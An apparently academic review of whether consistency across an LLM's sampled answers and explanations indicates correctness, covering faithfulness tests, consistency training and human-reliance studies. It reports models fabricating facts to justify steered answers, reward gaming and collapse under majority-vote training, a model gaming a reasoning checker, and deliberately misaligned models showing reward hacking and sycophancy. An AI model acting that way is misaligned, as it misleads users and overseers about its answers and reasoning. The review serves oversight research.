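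Cox and colleagues next pushed the activity along this direction while the model wrote. This flipped answers more often than equally strong pushes in unrelated directions did. The models then justified their new answers in two main ways. Sometimes they stated true facts and drew a conclusion that did not follow. Other times they invented a fact. For example, one model, pushed towards "yes" on a question about the footballer Lionel Messi, wrote that Messi is a basketball player. Checking whether an explanation is consistent is less likely to catch an invented fact, because the answer follows from it.

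The researchers kept pushing the model along the direction while it wrote, so the experiment shows that the direction influences the answer, but not that the answer was fixed beforehand. Better evidence that it was fixed comes from replacing the reasoning with dots, which changed at most 20% of the answers in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task. Even a settled answer could be overturned, though. When the researchers replaced the reasoning with a misleading argument, every model changed more than half of its answers about anachronisms.

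These models are small, and most of the tasks were easy enough to answer without reasoning. Reasoning improved accuracy most on logical deduction, where the early activity also predicted the answer least well. This fits Lanham and colleagues' results on algebra. But when a model has settled its answer before the first word, ten sampled chains of thought all explain the same decision, so their agreement is little evidence of whether that decision was sound.

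### Deleting the stated reasons

If a model's stated reason mattered to its answer, removing that reason from the question should affect the answer. Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, used this idea to measure faithfulness alongside stability. They asked six models each of 150 medical exam questions ten times and compared the explanations. They also had each model name five clinical concepts behind its answer, deleted these from the question one at a time, and asked again. They counted a concept as causal if deleting it changed the answer.

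Only 23.3% of the concepts were causal. MiniMax-M2.5's explanations were very similar from sample to sample, scoring 0.88 on a scale where 1 means identical, but just 13% of its concepts were causal. A version of DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest similarity of the six models, 0.66, and the highest share of causal concepts, 33%. Across all models and questions, more consistent answers tended to have fewer causal concepts (a correlation of −0.47).

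These results seem to show that stable models are less faithful, but the test itself could produce much of this pattern. In a clear case, several findings support the same diagnosis. Deleting one leaves the others, so the answer stays the same even if the model used them all. Bolla and colleagues acknowledge this problem.

A model whose answers vary between runs causes the opposite problem. If it gives one answer 70% of the time and another 30%, two runs of the same prompt will differ 42% of the time, and the test could count each difference as proof that the deleted concept mattered. In Bolla and colleagues' worked example, a newborn has a cleft palate and a heart defect. Deleting "DiGeorge syndrome", one of the model's five concepts, counted as changing the answer, although their summary of the case never mentions the syndrome.

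Herrewijnen and colleagues raise a similar objection to most tests of faithfulness, which compare a model's answer before and after an edit. Models give different answers to identical prompts, and even deleting a comma can change the result, so a single changed answer doesn't show that the edit removed a real reason. Running both versions many times would account for the random variation, but accounting for sensitivity to wording also requires a comparison with edits that shouldn't change the answer.

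As in the rewording experiments, similar text did not reliably mean that the reasons agreed. In Bolla and colleagues' data, the average similarity between a model's explanations ranged from 0.66 to 0.89, but the lists of concepts from different samples overlapped by only 3% to 13%. Some of the gap is probably due to samples using different names for the same concept.

### Predicting the model's next answer

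Mayne and colleagues avoid artificial edits by testing whether an explanation helps predict what the model will do in a similar real case. In one of their seven datasets, a model reads a patient's details, decides whether the patient has heart disease and explains why. The researchers then find another patient in the data who differs in at most two details. Five other models predict the first model's answer for this second patient, once without the explanation and once with it. A faithful explanation should show how the model decides, and so improve the predictions.

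Because there is less room to improve when the predictions are already good, the researchers divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

$$\text{normalised gain}=\frac{\text{accuracy with explanation}-\text{accuracy without}}{1-\text{accuracy without}}$$

For instance, if accuracy rises from 70% to 80% with the explanation, the normalised gain is 33%, because a third of the errors have been corrected. The study covered 7,000 pairs of cases and 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Explanations raised accuracy for every model, with normalised gains of 11.0% to 36.5%.

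Any sensible explanation might help with such predictions, whether or not it describes what the model did. To test this, Mayne and colleagues swapped each explanation for one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. Gains fell in all five model families, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. In the GPT-5 family, for example, the gain was 35.9% with the models' own explanations and 31.7% with borrowed ones. A model's own explanations therefore do seem to contain some information about it that an unrelated model could not supply, but borrowed explanations provided 88% to 95% of the benefit.

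The study also partly addresses the objection about random variation. The researchers sampled two models repeatedly and calculated the highest score a predictor could get by always predicting the model's most common answer. This maximum was 77.8% for Qwen3-32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B, whereas the measured gains were about 35% for both. Randomness therefore accounts for about a third of Qwen's shortfall from a perfect score and about a seventh of Gemma's.

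In roughly 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, the explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one of these, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should go straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to go straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. Each explanation might look reasonable by itself, but the second choice contradicts the principle given for the first. Explanations helped least on these moral dilemmas, with an average gain of 6.0%, compared with 42.8% for predicting diabetes.

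Larger models seem better at identifying what their answers depend on. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked models to make small edits to a text that would reverse their own classification of it. Each doubling of model size raised the success rate by about 12 percentage points. This is compatible with Lanham and colleagues' findings, since a larger model could identify which words affect its answer and still not need to write out its reasoning. When Kalyvas and colleagues had models name their key reasons first, the edits became more plausible, in that they overlapped more with evidence people had marked as important, but less faithful, in that they reversed the classification less often.

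### Whether the tests measure faithfulness

Parcalabescu and Frank argue that the cue, truncation and word-insertion tests don't measure faithfulness. The tests compare a model's outputs with one another, but faithfulness is a relation between an explanation and the process inside the model. One part of a model could produce the answer and another part a matching explanation. Parcalabescu and Frank therefore call these tests of "self-consistency", meaning that a model's outputs fit together when the input changes, not that repeated samples give the same answer. They consider self-consistency necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness.

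Their own measure, CC-SHAP, checks whether the answer and the explanation depend on the same parts of the input. It uses Shapley values, which estimate how much each input token contributes to an output by hiding different combinations of tokens. The program calculates the contributions to the answer, scales them so that their sizes add up to 1, and does the same for each token of the explanation before averaging. The score is the cosine similarity of the two sets of contributions, which is 1 if they have the same proportions:

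$$\text{CC-SHAP}=\frac{\sum_j a_j e_j}{\sqrt{\sum_j a_j^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j e_j^2}}$$

Here aⱼ and eⱼ are the contributions of token j to the answer and the explanation. Suppose a hint, the word "humid" and the word "air" contribute 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to the answer "heavier", but 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3 to the explanation. CC-SHAP is then 0.44. If the contributions to the explanation were 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, CC-SHAP would be 0.98. However, a high score doesn't mean the explanation mentions the hint. A model that makes up a reason to fit the hinted answer may rely heavily on the hint while writing the explanation, and so get a high score. Parcalabescu and Frank present CC-SHAP as another measure of self-consistency, though one closer to the model's inner workings.

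Researchers ran CC-SHAP and eight existing tests on 11 models, and the tests disagreed widely. On one task, the share of a LLaMA 2 model's explanations that counted as faithful ranged from 1% to 65%, depending on the test. GPT-2, an early and weak model, often scored exactly 0% or 100% because it ignored the changes the tests made. It therefore looked faithful when a test checked whether a hint changed its answer, but unfaithful when a test checked whether cutting its reasoning did. Most of the tests also gave considerably different results when the researchers repeated them, because the model wrote new explanations each time. CC-SHAP's results hardly varied, though this does not show that they are correct.

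One reply is to test faithfulness measures on models whose reasons are known. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, made two versions of a model, mainly by adding false facts to its prompt. For example, one version treats the singer Rihanna as a researcher and the other treats her as a lawyer. Both answer "no" when asked whether she is a singer, but "she is a researcher" is a faithful explanation only for the first. For that version, a good measure should score "she is a researcher" higher than "she is a lawyer".

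No measure beat guessing in all eight combinations of model and task. Rewording the chain of thought did best, clearly beating guessing in five. CC-SHAP was the best of the three measures for explanations written after the answer, but it rated the faithful explanation higher anywhere from 35% to 90% of the time. These results support Parcalabescu and Frank's doubts and extend them to CC-SHAP. They may somewhat understate how well the measures work, because the models didn't always adopt the false facts, and pass-or-fail measures often gave both explanations the same result, which counted as a failure.

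Another reply is that an overseer may not need to know exactly what happens inside the model. An explanation that reliably predicts how the model will answer similar questions is useful even if the internal process looks different. Mayne and colleagues define faithfulness this way. Under their definition, researchers should measure agreement between outputs, as long as the test covers cases where the explanation implies an answer.

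### Explanations that fit the opposite answer

Zhao and Daumé (2025), in *A Necessary Step toward Faithfulness*, test a more basic requirement, that an explanation should support the model's answer more than the opposite answer. In their example, GPT-4 explains why a hotel review is genuine and, separately, why it is fake. Both times it cites the review's positive language, so that reason can't explain why it would choose one answer over the other.

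Their score compares the odds that the model gives its answer, a, before and after it reads the explanation, e:

$$C=\ln\frac{P(a\mid q,e)}{P(\text{not }a\mid q,e)}-\ln\frac{P(a\mid q)}{P(\text{not }a\mid q)}$$

Here q is the question. If a model assigns a 90% probability to a review being fake, and 95% once its own explanation is included in the input, the odds rise from 9 to 19 and the score is 0.75. If the probability instead drops to 80%, the odds fall to 4 and the score is −0.81.

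Zhao and Daumé tested three models on hotel and product reviews, and between 62% and 86% of the explanations failed. A failed explanation doesn't necessarily favour the opposite answer. In the second example, for instance, the model still classifies the review as probably fake. The researchers had also trained the models to high accuracy on reviews without explanations. A model that is already nearly certain can't become much more certain, and any unfamiliar extra text might make it less so. Adding irrelevant text of the same length would show how much of the failure rate comes from the added text alone.

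### What a faithful explanation adds

A model can be competent even if it misreports its reasons. Suppose a model internally compares molecular weights but always explains its answer about humid air by saying that vapour rises. It will still be right about other gases, such as methane, carbon dioxide and hydrogen. An overseer who judged the model by its explanations would underrate it, but testing it on those gases would reveal its ability. Bartsch and colleagues saw something similar when GPT-4 continued number sequences correctly but could not state the rule.

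A faithful explanation can also be wrong. If a model actually uses the rule "adding something adds weight", and its explanations give that rule in every sample, they are stable and faithful but mistaken. Their faithfulness is still valuable, because it lets an expert see which belief to correct.

Faithfulness therefore determines what an overseer gains by checking an explanation. If she shows that added water doesn't make air heavier, she removes the basis for the answer of the model that relied on that claim. She can also refute the other model's explanation by showing that rising vapour has nothing to do with the weight of air, but that model's answer never depended on the explanation and is still correct.

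## What happens when models are trained to be consistent

Agreement among a model's answers is informative only if the answers tend to vary when the model lacks the relevant knowledge, and training can remove that tendency. If developers reward a model for giving consistent answers, it can earn the reward by repeating a wrong answer as easily as a right one.

Developers still have a good reason to train models for consistency, since it needs no answer key. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) point out that Llama, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 2.5 were trained partly with related methods, in which a model produces several answers and developers train it on the best-scoring ones.

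### Rewarding the majority answer

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a program scores each attempt with a number called a reward, and the developers adjust the model's parameters to make high-scoring attempts more probable. The reward usually comes from an answer key. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) replaced the key with a vote:

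1. Take 16 questions and sample 32 chains of thought for each.
2. Find the most common final answer to each question.
3. Give a reward of 1 to every sample with that answer and 0 to the rest.
4. Adjust the parameters, then repeat with new questions and the adjusted model.

The adjustment depends on how far each reward is above or below the average for its question. If a share p of the samples give the majority answer, the average reward is p, so the rewards for those samples are 1 − p above average and the rest are p below it.

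A short derivation shows where this leads. Consider a single question, and suppose the model chooses among whole answers by applying softmax to a score z for each. Let m be the majority answer and a any other answer. The average reward is p_m, the probability of the majority answer. A small step of size η in the direction that increases it fastest changes the scores by

$$\Delta z_m=\eta\,p_m(1-p_m),\qquad \Delta z_a=-\eta\,p_m p_a$$

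The ratio of the two probabilities then becomes

$$\frac{p_m'}{p_a'}=\frac{p_m}{p_a}\,e^{\,\eta\,p_m(1-p_m+p_a)}$$

The exponent is positive and the formula does not depend on which answer is correct, so the leading answer, right or wrong, gains on every other answer at every step until it has practically all the probability.

The model answers the humid-air question with "heavier" 60% of the time, "lighter" 30% and "no difference" 10%. With η = 1, one step raises "heavier" to 69% and lowers "lighter" to 23%. After seven steps, "heavier" is at 90% and "lighter" at 6%. If "lighter" had started at 60%, the same steps would have made the model reliably right.

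On a single question in isolation, this training can at best make each sample as accurate as the vote already was. But a model uses the same parameters for every question, so training on one question also changes its answers to others. The model may learn better ways of reasoning, or a habit that earns the reward without any reasoning.

### Early gains and later collapse

Shafayat and colleagues saw both outcomes. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of mathematics problems and tested it on competition problems it had not trained on. Its best accuracy was about double the original model's. With two of the training sets, its best accuracy matched the best from training on true answers.

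The third set, DAPO, has about 17,400 harder problems. Accuracy rose for the first 400 to 600 steps, then collapsed just as the reward jumped. After 1,200 steps, the model answered every problem with 1 and some meaningless text. When asked how many positive perfect squares below 2023 are divisible by 5, it wrote "espionage" and then the answer 1, though the correct answer is eight. If a model gives the same answer to everything, its answers always match, so it gets the highest possible reward.

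Agreement among a model's answers can stop being a useful way to find errors even when accuracy doesn't collapse. When Shafayat and colleagues trained the model on only the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, the model improved and its accuracy stayed high. But for nearly every problem, it ended up giving the same answer each time, so resampling could no longer show which answers were wrong.

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) tried majority-vote rewards on more models and subjects in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* Only a model specialised in mathematics benefited reliably. Qwen2.5-3B, trained on science questions, improved at first but collapsed after about 500 steps. It later answered 0 to unrelated problems, so its answers agreed perfectly even when they contradicted its reasoning. When asked how much sucrose to dissolve in 100 grams of water for a given concentration,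 it correctly worked out 68.4 grams but gave 0 as its final answer. In another problem, it derived the correct formula for a wheel's maximum speed and again answered 0.

*From the Inside Out*, by Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026), tracks agreement and accuracy as Qwen2.5-7B trained on the 2024 AIME. Agreement rose much faster with majority-vote rewards than with true answers. Accuracy levelled off at around step 125, once agreement had reached its ceiling. Voting raised accuracy from 7.5% to 22.1%, compared with 62.7% for training on true answers. That comparison exaggerates the difference in reasoning ability, because the researchers tested the model on its training problems, and a model trained on the true answers could learn them. Yang and colleagues also gave less weight to questions on which the samples had become too uniform and used a better voting method, but this raised accuracy to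 only 23.5%.

### Why the labels matter

Wrong majority answers alone don't explain the collapse. In a separate experiment, Rahman and colleagues replaced some correct answers in the answer key with the model's own most common wrong answer. On mathematics and science, Qwen models still improved when 70% of the key was wrong. Llama models, and a Qwen model working on graph puzzles, did worse once half of the key was wrong.

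Shafayat and colleagues tried using the original model's majority answers as fixed labels throughout training. This prevented the collapse and gave about the same accuracy as updating the vote. If the fixed label for a problem is 25, the model earns nothing by answering 1, whereas an updated label changes to 1 as soon as most of its sampled answers are 1. The main danger therefore seems to be that the model can change what counts as correct.

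They also found that they could decide when to stop training by using a small set of problems with known answers, 1% of DAPO. Training only on the easiest third of the problems prevented collapse for as long as they ran it, even when they picked that third by agreement, without an answer key.

Earlier training also affects whether majority-vote rewards work. A Llama model that had failed with these rewards improved with them after Rahman and colleagues first trained it on worked reasoning for 43,500 mathematics problems. Training it on the solutions alone did not help. Before this training, Llama's chains of thought were more varied than Qwen's but often failed to support its right answers, so variety was no better a sign of understanding than agreement.

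### Rewarding steady reasoning

A model that answers 0 to every question earns full marks from a vote among its own sampled answers, because the vote ignores the reasoning. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) make this point in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* and propose CoVo, a reward based on the reasoning that leads to the answer. They split each chain of thought into steps. Before each step, they measure the probability the model assigns to the answer that chain eventually reaches, compared with the answers other samples reached.

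Consistency is the share of these checkpoints at which the chain's final answer is the most probable. Volatility is how far into the chain another answer was last more probable, as a fraction of the chain's steps. Suppose a five-step chain ends in "lighter", and "heavier" is more probable only after the first step. Consistency is 4/5 and volatility is 1/5. If "heavier" is also more probable after the third step, both are 3/5. The simplest form of the reward subtracts volatility from consistency, which gives 0.6 for the first chain and 0 for the second, and then averages the results over all chains with the same answer. The full method combines the two measures so that outliers have less effect, and adds a bonus for exploring less probable reasoning.

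Correct chains tended to settle on their answer earlier and waver less. After training with CoVo, Qwen2.5-3B got 68.2% on MATH-500, up from 63.6%. A majority-vote reward gave 67.8%, and a common method that uses the true answers gave 67.4%. CoVo's leads over these two methods are tiny, at two and four problems out of 500. The results show that a model can improve without an answer key, but they don't show that rewarding how a chain reaches its answer works better than rewarding agreement with the majority.

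CoVo also has a weakness. A chain whose answer is fixed before the first step and never changes gets the highest consistency and the lowest volatility, whether or not the answer is right. The small models whose answers were often fixed before they began to reason would score well on this measure.

### Making the reasoning match the answer

Training on correct answers can also make explanations worse. In *CLARITY*, Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on multiple-choice questions from a judicial exam, rewarding it only for choosing the right answer. Accuracy rose, but the share of responses whose reasoning contradicted the final answer went from 7% to 31%.

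Their remedy adds a second model, which reads the trained model's reasoning and lists the options judged correct there. The trained model loses reward if this list differs from its final answer, or if the reasoning contains no clear verdicts. The second model can be small because it needs no legal knowledge to recognise a phrase like "option B is invalid". The method still uses an answer key to reward correct choices.

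Averaged across law and medicine, the reasoning matched the answer in 91.8% of responses, up from 75.3% with ordinary training. The share of responses that were both correct and consistent rose from 51.4% to 58.9%. Accuracy hardly changed, at 61.3% compared with 61.1%. The counts for the legal questions show how this affected consistency as a signal. The two accuracy figures at the bottom are calculated from those counts.

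| | Ordinary training | CLARity |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, matching reasoning | 951 | 1,150 |
| Right answer, contradictory reasoning | 285 | 42 |
| Wrong answer, matching reasoning | 513 | 840 |
| Wrong answer, contradictory reasoning | 365 | 82 |
| Accuracy, all responses | 58.5% | 56.4% |
| Accuracy when the reasoning matches | 65.0% | 57.8% |

An overseer who accepted only responses whose reasoning matched the answer would gain 6.5 points of accuracy with ordinary training, but 1.4 with CLARity. The AUROC of matching reasoning as a yes-or-no signal of correctness falls from 0.59 to 0.53. CLARity removed most of the contradictions from right answers, but it also removed most of those from wrong answers, where they had helped reveal the error.

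Readers may still benefit, since legal and medical experts who rated 50 responses gave CLARity's an average of 3.5 out of 5 for correctness, compared with 3.3 for those from ordinary training. The model can also game the reward. When Lin and colleagues left out the short first stage of training, which rewards going through the options one by one, the model drifted towards short, superficial reasoning with little for the checker to flag.

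### Explanations that carry over to other questions

An earlier method trains models to apply their explanations consistently. Chen, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Consistent Natural-Language Explanations via Explanation-Consistency Finetuning*, give the example of a model that says sparrows can fly because all birds can fly, but then says penguins cannot. To produce training data, they had GPT-4 write follow-up questions to an explanation and Claude 2 answer them consistently with that explanation. They then trained Llama 2 13B on the results.

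Consistency here is the share of follow-up answers that matched what a reader would expect from the original explanation. A language model stood in for the reader. Consistency rose from 66.7% to 73.3% on the four datasets used in training, and from 76.1% to 79.4% on seven others. Average accuracy rose by two to three points, although accuracy fell on three of the seven other datasets.

The bird example also shows the risk of training for consistency. A model can make its answers consistent by dropping the claim that all birds can fly or by saying that penguins can fly. The paper illustrates a consistent training answer with "all birds can fly so penguins can fly". Training on such answers would turn a false generalisation into a firm error about penguins.

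After training, consistency improved by about 6% on questions the model got right and about 1% on those it got wrong. Its correlation with accuracy rose from 0.10 to 0.19, so in this case training made consistency a slightly better indicator of accuracy, though still a weak one. The source of the training data may have helped, because GPT-4 and Claude 2 had more knowledge than the model being trained. When Chen and colleagues had Llama generate its own training data for one dataset, consistency improved by 4.4% but accuracy fell by 5.4%.

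### Consistent misbehaviour

Consistency training can also affect how a model treats its users. Africa and Mani, of the UK AI Security Institute, applied seven kinds of consistency training to models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. Some methods trained a model on its own most confident or revised answers. Others trained it to respond to a prompt containing a biasing cue as it would if the cue were absent.

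The effect of consistency training depended on the type of misbehaviour. Some models had learned to exploit flaws in how a task is scored (reward hacking), for example by hard-coding the answers to a test. Consistency training reduced this in 63% of runs. Others had become broadly harmful after training on a narrow set of bad examples (emergent misalignment), and consistency training reduced this in 72% of runs. But it reduced sycophancy in only 25% of runs and usually made it worse. The sycophantic models confirmed users' wrong answers to problems about greatest common divisors. For models that relied on misleading patterns in restaurant reviews, the results were evenly split.

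Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training suppresses unstable behaviour and reinforces stable behaviour. The sycophantic replies followed one template of validation and praise, while reward hacking took many forms. This resembles the difference between errors that repeat and errors that vary. Their measurement supports their suggestion only indirectly, because it compares the outputs of a small and a large model rather than repeated samples from one model.

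In a control experiment, training models on their own ordinary outputs, without selecting for consistency, reduced reward hacking about as often as consistency training did and left sycophancy almost unchanged. Much of the apparent benefit may therefore come from further training of any kind, while selecting or revising answers seems to contribute to the increase in sycophancy.

Size and earlier training also matter. In exploratory single runs on models with 70 billion parameters, emergent misalignment disappeared, but reward hacking got worse. Sycophancy rose by an average of 19.8 percentage points in base Llama models and hardly changed in versions already trained to follow instructions. Earlier researchers had reduced sycophancy with the same cue-based methods. Africa and Mani attribute the different results to the models' starting points. An ordinary model usually gives a sound answer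 when the cue is absent, so training it to copy that answer helps, but their models were already sycophantic. They recommend testing for misbehaviour again after consistency training, using models of the size developers intend to release.

### Training for faithful explanations

A reward can also depend on whether the explanation reflects what changed the model's answer. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) insert a word or a user's opinion into a question and record whether the answer changes. They reward the model for mentioning the insertion in its explanation if the insertion changed the answer, and for leaving it out if it didn't.

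In the researchers' example, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and the model answers that Jordan wants to be helpful. When the word "secretly" is inserted, the model answers that Jordan wants to take credit. A faithful explanation must now mention the secrecy. Repeating one stock explanation would not reliably earn the reward, because what an explanation should mention depends on how each insertion affects the model's answer.

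The researchers scored two models with 8 billion parameters by the correlation between an insertion's influence and whether the model mentioned it. A model that mentions every insertion or none scores 0. Training raised the correlation from near zero to as much as 0.66, and to 0.69 on a set of questions not used in training. But the improvement carried over poorly from one kind of insertion to another. Training on random words made Llama somewhat better at disclosing the influence of users' opinions but did not help Qwen, and training on opinions did not help either model with random words. An overseer therefore can't assume that a model trained to disclose one kind of influence will disclose others.

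Cheah and colleagues also trained models only to predict whether an insertion had changed their decision. The predictions became about as accurate as the disclosures, but the models still didn't mention the insertions' influence when they explained their answers.

### What an overseer should ask about training

Before relying on consistency, an overseer should find out whether training rewarded it, directly or through a related measure such as confidence, and where the training labels came from. If training did reward consistency, high consistency may only show that the training worked. Known answers or labels fixed in advance limit how much a model can gain by repeating itself. A vote over the model's own answers doesn't set that limit, because the vote changes as the model does.

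She also needs to know which form of consistency the developers rewarded. CLARity made contradictions between a model's reasoning and its answer much rarer, so she can learn little about the model's answers from finding none. A check that wasn't used in training is more likely to be informative, although training on one measure can affect others.

Finally, she should check that any error rate for the model's consistent answers was measured after the last round of training. An earlier figure could be badly out of date. In the DAPO experiment, the model went from its best accuracy to answering 1 to everything within 800 steps.

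## Studies of people shown consistent and inconsistent answers

Comparing a model's samples helps an overseer only if she becomes more suspicious when they conflict and, when they agree, still looks for errors the model repeats.

### What a single answer gives away

Most users see one answer and have to judge it by its content and style. Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026), in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, looked for visible signs of error in the output of Apple's on-device model, which has about 3 billion parameters and which developers can build into their apps. They collected 3,019 short, high-confidence answers, of which 858 were right and 2,161 wrong, and measured 15 features that a user could see, such as length, readability, hedging words and stated confidence. A classifier using all 15 features separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.55, barely better than guessing.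 For three comparable models, the AUROC was between 0.54 and 0.64, so the problem isn't limited to Apple's model.

The audit had no human participants. A user who knows the subject might notice a false claim, which none of the 15 features would detect, but other users have little besides the style to judge by.

Pandey and colleagues also compared signals that a developer could compute on trivia questions and school mathematics. The table gives the AUROC of each.

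| Signal | Trivia | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Hedging compared with checking in the reasoning | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| Length of the response | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| Agreement among five samples | 0.75 | 0.79 |

Only agreement worked on both tasks. In a further test on 103 factual questions, a program withheld the answer when the five samples disagreed too much. The published percentages imply that it blocked 54 of the model's 59 wrong answers, but also 20 of its 44 right ones. Nearly all of this small model's errors must have varied between samples, which is less common in larger models.

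A program like this makes the decision for the user. The alternative is to show her the disagreement and let her decide.

### Explanations that contradict themselves

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. The researchers chose questions that most people get wrong without help. With each question, participants read a response from a fictional model called Theta, which was right half the time. Some responses included an explanation, links to sources or both. When there were no sources, an explanation raised agreement with right answers from 67% to 78%, and with wrong answers from 78% to 83%.

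Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one case, the answer to the Brazil question was "yes", but the explanation gave Brazil's population as 213 million and South America's as about 430 million. Participants accepted the wrong answer 69.7% of the time when its explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it was consistent.

Kim and colleagues didn't test how such contradictions affect reliance on right answers, because none of the 12 explanations for right answers contained one. If contradictions made people reject right answers as often as wrong ones, they would lower trust without helping people tell which answers were right. The contradictions also weren't assigned at random, so the three questions that had them may have differed from the rest in other ways.

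These contradictions also revealed the correct answer. Participants could see that 213 million is about half of 430 million, so they may have worked out the answer instead of treating the contradiction as a warning. Even with these figures, about seven in ten participants accepted the wrong answer. By contrast, two samples that conflict about humid air might contain only the words "lighter" and "heavier", which would leave the reader to guess.

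Relying less on an AI does not necessarily lead to better decisions. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), an AI's consistency affected every secondary measure of reliance but not participants' accuracy.

### Two or three passages

In *One vs. Many*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) asked 252 people which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. After answering, each participant read one, two or three AI-generated passages, each naming either the United Kingdom, which is correct, or Germany. Participants then answered three comprehension questions and rated the AI's ability.

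Conflicting passages lowered people's ratings of the AI by about 0.16 standard deviations. In a regression, they also raised comprehension scores by about 0.13 standard deviations. The gain in comprehension appeared with two passages but not with three, possibly because people given three skimmed them or followed the majority.

The regression behind the comprehension result couldn't separate the effect of conflict between passages from the effect of having read at least one right passage. This is because passages conflict exactly when some are right and others wrong, and the regression had a separate term for each possible share of right passages. The raw comprehension scores were similar whether or not the passages agreed.

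Lee and colleagues also counted how many people switched to the answer that most of the passages gave. The table combines their counts for two and three agreeing passages.

| Participant's first answer | Passages | Switched to the majority answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right | All wrong | 15 of 16 (94%) |
| Right | Two wrong, one right | 11 of 16 (69%) |
| Wrong | All right | 25 of 26 (96%) |
| Wrong | Two right, one wrong | 27 of 38 (71%) |

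One dissenting passage reduced switching by 25 percentage points, whether the majority was right or wrong. When the majority was wrong, the drop could be due to chance, since only 32 people had started with the right answer and then seen a wrong majority. The drop is statistically clearer when the majority was right. Conflict seems to have made people less willing to change their answers in general, without making them better at telling which passages to believe.

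### When the answers agree on an error

Repetition alone can reassure people. Before their main experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT. Some said they became more confident because it kept giving the same answer.

Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) measured the harm directly in *More Isn't Always Better*. Their 348 participants each judged 50 cases, predicting whether a person earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone on a speed date would want to meet again. They gave a first answer, saw advice from one, three or five AIs, and then gave a final answer. The table covers panels of three AIs, in cases where the participant's first answer differed from the majority's.

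| Task | Switched to a right majority, split panel | Switched to a right majority, unanimous panel | Kept own right answer, split panel | Kept own right answer, unanimous panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 46% | 90% | 60% | 21% |
| Reoffending | 31% | 54% | 75% | 42% |
| Dating | 37% | 59% | 65% | 32% |

In the income task, when three AIs agreed on a wrong answer, people gave up their own right answer about four times in five. Following unanimous panels still helped on average, because those panels were usually right. Panels of three led to better decisions than a single AI on two of the three tasks, and panels of five gave no further benefit. The AIs were decision trees, simple programs that the researchers built from different random parts of the data, so their agreement was probably better evidence than agreement between samples from one language model.

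*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) examines how people react to agreement that carries no information. In the study, 240 people judged whether used cars were overpriced. GPT-5.1 assessed each car three times, from the photographs alone, from the specifications alone and from both together. Everyone saw the combined verdict, and half also saw the other two. The researchers chose the cars so that the combined verdict was right 75% of the time whether the other two agreed or conflicted.

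When the two assessments agreed, showing them raised the share of people who followed right advice from 70.8% to 80.0%, but cut the share who rejected wrong advice from 37.5% to 25.0%. When the assessments conflicted, people followed right advice about 69% of the time and rejected wrong advice about 46% of the time, whether or not they saw the assessments. The experiment included only eight wrong verdicts with agreeing assessments and eight with conflicting ones, so the exact figures for wrong advice may not hold for other cars.

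These results allow a rough estimate of when showing agreement does more good than harm. It added 9.2 percentage points to accuracy when the advice was right and subtracted 12.5 when it was wrong. If a share a of the agreeing answers are right, the net change in the reader's accuracy, in percentage points, is

$$9.2\,a-12.5\,(1-a)$$

This is positive only if a is above 58%. If other readers reacted in the same way, showing the agreement would add about 8 points on the financial exam questions that Zhang and colleagues reworded, where about 94% of the highly consistent answers were right. It would subtract about 1 point for GPT-4.1 on graduate science questions, where only 52% of the high-agreement answers were right.

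A reader can also become more accurate overall while catching fewer errors, simply by deferring more often to a model that is usually right. An overseer whose job is to catch errors should therefore ask how many of them vary. Imagine a reader who rejects 40% of wrong answers when she sees one sample. With several samples on display, she rejects 60% of the wrong answers whose samples conflict but only 25% of those whose samples agree. If a share v of the errors vary, she catches

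$$0.60\,v+0.25\,(1-v)$$

of them. The display helps her only if v is above 43%. On the financial questions, where about 60% of errors were consistent, she would catch 39%, slightly fewer than without the display. With Apple's model, where 54 of 59 errors varied enough for the filter to block them, she would catch 57%. Mishra and colleagues' participants hardly reacted to conflict at all, so for readers like them the display would reduce the number of errors caught at almost any value of v.

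### Readers who know the subject

Agreement from an AI may lead even experienced people to keep a wrong answer when they have also seen an explanation for the right one. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026), 23 experienced trivia players competed in teams, each with two AI teammates. On some questions, the players agreed on an answer, saw each AI's answer, confidence and explanation, and then made a final choice. Working with AI improved their results overall. But when a team's first answer was wrong and one AI agreed with it while the other was right, the team failed to adopt the right answer 64.5% of the time. Strong teams were especially prone to this.

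Explanations had some influence on the players, who gave up wrong answers 12% more often when an explanation cited specific clues from the question. However, their trust depended on features such as quotations and superficial similarity to the question, rather than on features that predicted a right answer, such as coherent reasoning. Liking an explanation is generally a weak test of whether the answer is right. Readers in Pal and colleagues' study preferred explanations that led different models to the same answer, although that answer can be wrong.

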